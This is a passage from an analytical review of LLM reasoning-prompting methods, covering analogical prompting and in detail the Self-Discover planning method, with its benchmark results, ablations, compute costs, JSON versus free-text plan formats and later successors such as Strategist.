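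Gwak and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weights earlier tokens as it produces each new one. While answering, Llama-3.1-8B gave more attention to the exemplar in the same-pass condition and more to the test question in the pasted condition. The difference was statistically very clear and concentrated in the network's lower and upper layers. But position alone could produce this pattern, because the test question comes before the exemplar in the same-pass prompt and after it, close to the answer, in the pasted prompt. The analysis shows that one small model processed the two prompts differently, but not that the difference in attention caused the difference in accuracy. Researchers could test that by keeping the order of the text fixed, or by altering the attention directly and seeing whether the answers change.

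### Whether this is analogical reasoning

Yasunaga and colleagues took inspiration from human analogy, and Qin and colleagues tested whether language models can reason that way. Psychologists have found that people benefit from recalling relevant experience but seldom from recalling irrelevant experience. GPT-3.5 did better in maths with irrelevant exemplars than with relevant ones, so Qin and colleagues concluded that language models "cannot always perform analogical reasoning".

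That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A person who recalled a similar problem but misremembered its solution would also do badly, and that wouldn't show they couldn't reason by analogy. The improvement on MATH with GPT-4's answers suggests that GPT-3.5 could use a relevant example when the example was sound.

The word "relevant" is also looser here than in psychology. In Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, an analogy matches the parts of one situation one-to-one with the parts of another, so that the relations between them carry over. The marbles and the airline meals in the earlier example match in this sense, although they share little vocabulary. Qin and colleagues measured how similar the questions and the reasoning steps were in meaning, and two problems on the same topic can score high on this measure even if they need different methods.

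Direct tests for structure have had mixed results. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) argues that nothing in a language model enforces one-to-one matching. It cites a benchmark of more than 400 scientific analogies on which GPT-4 often chose matches with the wrong structure. It also cites a comparison in which models solved "A is to B as C is to what?" puzzles about as well as children aged 7 to 12, but largely by choosing words associated with C.

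*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found more evidence of analogical ability in models. When models matched stories that had the same underlying structure but few words in common, their middle layers increasingly separated true analogies from false ones, and closer alignment between the two stories was associated with success. Applying a relation to a new case was harder. The researchers took analogies that models had got wrong and replaced the first pair of terms with a pair from an analogy they had got right. This changed the models' behaviour in at most 38.4% of cases, which suggests that models often struggled to apply the relation rather than to recognise it.

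## Self-Discover: the model writes a plan for each task

Analogical prompting gives a model solved problems to work from, while Self-Discover has it fill in a form that lists named steps with a blank after each one. The model designs the form itself, normally once per task, and then fills in a new copy for every question.

Pei Zhou and colleagues designed a way to find each task's underlying structure, drawing on research into human problem-solving, including a 1958 theory by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. In their account, people facing a new problem first look for skills that might help, then apply them to the problem, and finally connect them into a way of solving it. Self-Discover has one step for each of these stages.

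### From general hints to a plan

Self-Discover starts with a list of 39 reasoning modules, which are general hints taken from Promptbreeder, a 2023 system that evolves prompts. One module is a question about how to simplify the problem, and another is "Let's think step by step." Some are poorly suited to a model working alone. One is about seeking input from other people, and several are about improving a "current best solution," which the model doesn't have yet.

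The model makes its plan in three calls. The last column below shows the results for a task about counting coloured objects.

| Step | What the model receives | What it writes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | All the modules and a few questions without answers | A list of useful modules | Go step by step; break the problem down |
| ADAPT | The selected modules and the questions | The modules, reworded for the task | Analyse each item step by step; break down by type and colour |
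| IMPLEMENT | The reworded modules, the questions, and a plan that a person wrote for a different task | A plan in JSON, a data format made of named fields | Fields for each item's type and colour, the counts by colour, by type and by both, and the final answer |

In a fourth call, the model receives the plan with a question and fills in the fields. The prompt warns it not to "simply rephrase the keys", meaning the field names. In symbols, the four calls are:

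D_S = M(p_S ‖ D ‖ t_i)

D_A = M(p_A ‖ D_S ‖ t_i)

D_I = M(p_I ‖ S_human ‖ D_A ‖ t_i)

A = M(D_I ‖ t), for every question t in the task T

M is the model, and ‖ joins pieces of text into one prompt. D is the full set of modules, t_i stands for the example questions, and each p is the instruction for that step. S_human is the human-written plan, which shows the model what a plan looks like. D_S, D_A and D_I are the selected modules, the adapted modules and the finished plan, and A is the answer. (The February 2024 preprint by Pei Zhou and colleagues misprints p_I as p_A in the third line and D_I as D_S in the fourth.)

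The method needs no labelled answers, but people still supply the modules and the sample plan. SELECT picks many modules, about 12 per task on average across 25 tasks, based on the published counts. The most common module, chosen for 21 tasks, was to make a step-by-step plan and carry it out.

### An example with a heptagon

One BBH task gives the model drawing commands in SVG, a text format for images, and asks what shape they draw. The commands in the paper's example move a pen through a series of coordinates:

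(55.57, 80.69) → (57.38, 65.80) → (48.90, 57.46) → (45.58, 47.78) → (53.25, 36.07) → (66.29, 48.90) → (78.69, 61.09) → (55.57, 80.69)

With chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrote that the shape seemed to have four sides and answered "kite". With Plan-and-Solve, it wrongly stated that the path doesn't close and gave the same answer. The Self-Discover plan had fields for the start and end of every line segment, followed by fields for whether the path was continuous and closed. As the model filled them in, it noted that the last segment returns to the starting point. It counted seven distinct points and correctly answered "heptagon".

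The example suits this kind of plan especially well. The two segments that meet at (66.29, 48.90) run in almost exactly the same direction, so the drawing looks like a hexagon. Counting the points is the only way to get the benchmark's answer, and the plan makes the model list them.

### Results

Pei Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 and PaLM 2-L, the large version of Google's PaLM 2, on the 23 BBH tasks, the social-reasoning benchmark T4D and 200 MATH problems.

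| Model | Method | BBH | T4D | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Direct answer | 58% | 51% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0-shot CoT | 75% | 52% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | Plan-and-Solve | 73% | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | Self-Discover | 81% | 85% | 73% |
| PaLM 2-L | Direct answer | 56% | 30% | 45% |
| PaLM 2-L | 0-shot CoT | 60% | 40% | 42% |
| PaLM 2-L | Plan-and-Solve | 61% | 42% | 49% |
| PaLM 2-L | Self-Discover | 67% | 69% | 50.5% |

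The gain on T4D is by far the largest. T4D's questions all have much the same form, so one good plan fits them all. On MATH, Self-Discover with GPT-4 beats CoT by only four questions out of 200. Self-Discover also had an advantage in that comparison, because the model had a worked demonstration to help it make its plans, while the baselines were zero-shot.

The paper's task-by-task scores on BBH are more mixed. GPT-4 did better with Self-Discover than with CoT on 14 tasks, the same on three and worse on six. Its unweighted average across tasks is about 78% with CoT and 82% with Self-Discover, a gap of less than four points, compared with six in the main table. For PaLM 2-L, however, the averages are about 59% and 68%, a wider gap than in the main table.

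GPT-4's largest gains and losses fall on different kinds of task:

| BBH task | 0-shot CoT | Self-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 61% | 90% |
| Identifying invalid arguments | 60% | 80% |
| Finding errors in translations | 50% | 70% |
| Spotting humorous edits to names | 80% | 97% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 92% | 70% |
| Tracking seven objects as people swap them | 80% | 68% |
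| Answering questions about a table of penguins | 100% | 90% |
| Working out who is lying from a chain of statements | 80% | 71% |

The gains are mostly on tasks that call for knowledge or judgement, and the losses on tasks where the model must carry exact values through many steps. PaLM 2-L's results are similar, with an average improvement over CoT of 19.7 points on tasks requiring world knowledge and 5.2 on algorithmic ones. Pei Zhou and colleagues suggest that combining several modules brings in knowledge that a single chain of thought would miss.

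They don't offer a similar explanation for GPT-4's losses. These may occur because a fixed form has the same fields for every question, while the number of steps in a long calculation depends on the numbers. If so, Self-Discover and CoT complement each other, since Sprague and colleagues found that CoT helps mainly with mathematics and logic.

### Which steps matter, and whether plans transfer

Pei Zhou and colleagues tested whether all three planning steps are necessary by running GPT-4 on four tasks with some steps left out. They also gave GPT-4 plans that PaLM 2-L had made, and compared those plans with prompts from OPRO. In OPRO, which Denny Zhou also co-authored, a language model repeatedly rewrites an instruction to raise its score on training examples.

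| What GPT-4 was given | Sarcasm | Film recommendation | T4D | Geometric shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-shot CoT | 89% | 73% | 50% | 43% |
| SELECT only | 90% | 73% | 65% | 50% |
| SELECT and ADAPT | 93% | 79% | 80% | 45% |
| All three steps | 94% | 86% | 85% | 61% |
| Plans made by PaLM 2-L | 94% | 79% | 79% | 57% |
| OPRO prompts made with PaLM 2-L | 94% | 74% | 52% | 43% |

Accuracy rose with each step on only two of the four tasks, sarcasm and T4D, although Pei Zhou and colleagues concluded that it improves consistently. SELECT alone made no difference to film recommendation, and adding ADAPT lowered the score on geometric shapes from 50% to 45%. The full method still did best on all four tasks. Its advantage on geometric shapes is uncertain because the CoT score is 43% here and 56% in the task-by-task results, so the gain is either 18 points or four.

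The plans from PaLM 2-L beat the OPRO prompts on three tasks and tied on one, although OPRO had used 20% of the data for training. PaLM 2-L's plans were up to seven points less accurate than GPT-4's own plans. A plan therefore contains information about the task that another model can use, but a stronger model writes a better plan.

Plans also helped weaker models. Llama 2 70B wrote poor plans itself, but with GPT-4's plan it scored 52% on a task about ambiguous pronouns, compared with 42% for CoT. GPT-3.5 improved from 51% to 56% on geometric shapes, with three worked demonstrations. Each result comes from a single task, so they show that plans can transfer between models but not how often this works.

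### Errors in mathematics

Pei Zhou and colleagues also checked the 200 MATH plans by hand. They counted a plan as correct if a human expert could solve the problem by following it, and 175 plans were correct. The model got 99 answers wrong, which matches PaLM 2-L's score of 50.5% rather than GPT-4's. Of these wrong answers, 25 came from bad plans and 74 from mistakes in carrying out correct plans.

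One faulty plan was for counting the numbers between 1 and 2005 that are multiples of 3 or 4 but not of 12. It said to add the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 4 and then subtract the multiples of 12 once. Each multiple of 12 is in both groups, so the model should have subtracted them twice:

668 + 501 − 2 × 167 = 835

In another problem, the plan was sound but the calculation was wrong. The model had to count the primes in the row of Pascal's triangle that begins 1, 6. It wrote the row correctly as 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1 and checked each number, but marked both sixes as prime.

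When the plan was correct, the model reached the right answer in 101 of 175 cases, or 58%. Better planning alone could have fixed only a quarter of the errors. Pei Zhou and colleagues recommended giving models tools or having them write code for the calculations.

### The claim about compute

The abstract states that Self-Discover needs 10 to 40 times less inference compute than methods such as self-consistency. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim as "far less compute". The figures come from counting calls to GPT-4 on two BBH tasks, film recommendation and geometric shapes. The factor of 10 comes from self-consistency, which used ten calls per question. The factor of 40 comes from a baseline that answered each question once with each module and took a majority vote.

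For a task with n questions, Self-Discover makes n + 3 calls and ten-sample self-consistency makes 10n. With 200 questions, that is 203 calls versus 2,000, so the factor of ten is nearly right. This reduction depends on using one plan for all the questions. On MATH, the model made a new plan for every problem, which takes 4n calls and lowers the ratio to 2.5.

Self-Discover calls are also longer than CoT calls, because the model has to read the plan, which averaged 224 tokens on BBH, and write out the completed fields each time. Pei Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that this makes each call more expensive. CoT also needs only one call per question, so Self-Discover saves nothing over CoT.

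Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) later measured the cost in dollars. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, they tested 23 models on mock papers for the final exam of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification. They put all of Self-Discover into one prompt, so the model chose its modules, adapted them and answered in a single response. On the multiple-choice questions, this cost an average of $0.69, compared with $0.26 for a direct answer and $2.84 for five-sample self-consistency. Counting calls therefore slightly exaggerates the saving, since self-consistency used five times as many calls as Self-Discover but cost about four times as much.

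Self-Discover takes less compute when it writes one plan for a whole task, but this version is not always the most accurate. Pei Zhou and colleagues compared it with writing a plan for each question, using 500 questions from ten subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. GPT-4 averaged 71.5% with CoT, 73.1% with one plan per subject and 78.7% with one plan per question. This casts some doubt on the premise that each task has its own reasoning structure, since questions within a subject such as business ethics or world history may require different reasoning.

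### JSON plans and free-text plans

Pei Zhou and colleagues chose a JSON-like format because it is easy to interpret and because earlier findings suggested that following JSON improves reasoning. Later experiments mostly suggest that it makes reasoning worse.

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five smaller models with and without format restrictions. Strict formats generally hurt reasoning but sometimes helped with classification, where they limit the possible answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.0% in ordinary text, 74.7% when told to use JSON and 49.3% when the prompt also specified the fields. Field order caused part of the damage on the last-letter task, where GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help.

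These forms had two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. A Self-Discover plan has many fields suited to the task, and puts the answer last. In *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025) tested whether such a plan avoids the problem. Their version makes a new plan for every question, in either JSON or ordinary prose. They compared both formats with the original method on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-Large.

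| Model | Plan | BBH | T4D (rebuilt) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | JSON, one per task | 86.6% | 100% | – |
| Llama | JSON, one per question | 85.1% | 73.2% | 63.5% |
| Llama | Free text, one per question | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| Mistral | JSON, one per task | 82.0% | 96.6% | – |
| Mistral | JSON, one per question | 83.1% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral | Free text, one per question | 85.6% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

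Free-text plans beat JSON plans in all six comparisons of plans written for each question. The gap is widest on MATH, at 12 points for Llama and nine for Mistral. Both gaps are several times GPT-4's original gain from Self-Discover on MATH, so the plan's format may matter more there than having a plan.

On T4D, by contrast, one JSON plan for the whole task beat separate plans of either kind by a wide margin. The original dataset isn't public, so Gunasekara and Ratnayake rebuilt it from the stories it was based on. When they showed the model five example questions before each free-text plan, Llama's score rose to 86.4%, still well short of 100%. Seeing several questions at once probably makes it easier to see what they have in common, and a shared plan also means the model doesn't have to plan well every time.

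The study doesn't test a free-text plan shared across a task, which might combine the advantages of both approaches. It also has no CoT baseline, so it can't show whether Self-Discover still improves on simple step-by-step reasoning with these models.

The effect of JSON on accuracy also depends on the model. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, with four output formats. On the reasoning tasks, requesting a format in the prompt lowered the average accuracy of each of the six open-weight models, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, gained 1.2 to 2.5 points. Much of the gain for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok came from logic puzzles, where the format seems to have kept their reasoning in order.

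For open-weight models, most of the accuracy loss came from the request for a format, not from software that forces the output to be valid. This matters for Self-Discover because it requests a format in its prompt. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. The same remedy could work for Self-Discover, with the model following its plan in prose.

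More detailed formatting instructions seem to do more harm. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 34% on hard MATH problems when the prompt had elaborate JSON instructions, 26 points below CoT. With the provider's plain JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields, the drop was nine points and not statistically significant. A detailed Self-Discover plan is probably closer to the elaborate instructions, although its fields are meant to guide the reasoning.

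### Newer models and successors

The CFA study is one of the few to try Self-Discover on a wide range of newer models, though in its shortened form. The averages across models were:

| Method | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.8% | 57.4% |
| Self-Discover, one prompt | 68.6% | 46.3% |
| CoT, three samples | 69.1% | 60.4% |
| CoT, five samples | 69.6% | 61.0% |

On multiple-choice questions, Self-Discover scored within a point of self-consistency and cost much less. On essays, it scored 11 points lower than answering directly. Shetty and colleagues suggest that elaborate planning doesn't suit an exam that rewards precise answers to a marking scheme. GPT-4.1 graded these essays, and the human grader marked only the three-sample CoT essays, so the size of the drop depends on one model's judgement. The study had no single-sample CoT condition, so the multiple-choice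 gain may come from writing out any reasoning at all.

The extra planning did not help at least one model with built-in reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.7% on multiple choice both with Self-Discover and with a direct question. On essays, it scored 61.7% with Self-Discover and 75.2% with three-sample CoT.

More recent work still aims to fit a strategy to each task, but replaces the written plan with a program. In *Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 writes programs that control how smaller models answer questions. A program can call several models, take a vote, run code or choose different routes for different questions. GPT-6 tests each program on sample questions, revises it based on the results and saves it in a library for later tasks.

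Self-Discover gives its model no such feedback on whether a plan works. To get that feedback, Strategist needs labelled questions and typically about 20,000 trial runs per benchmark. Its programs averaged 74.7% across 30 benchmarks and cost 39% less to run than the strongest of 18 existing methods on each benchmark, which averaged 74.0%. Self-Discover was among the 18, but Lu and colleagues give no separate score for it.

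The program that Strategist chose for BBH addresses the weakness in Self-Discover's MATH results. A very small model first judges whether a short piece of code could compute the answer. If so, an agent writes and runs the code. Otherwise, the program uses self-consistency. The program scored 85% on BBH, one point below the best existing method, at 55% of the cost.
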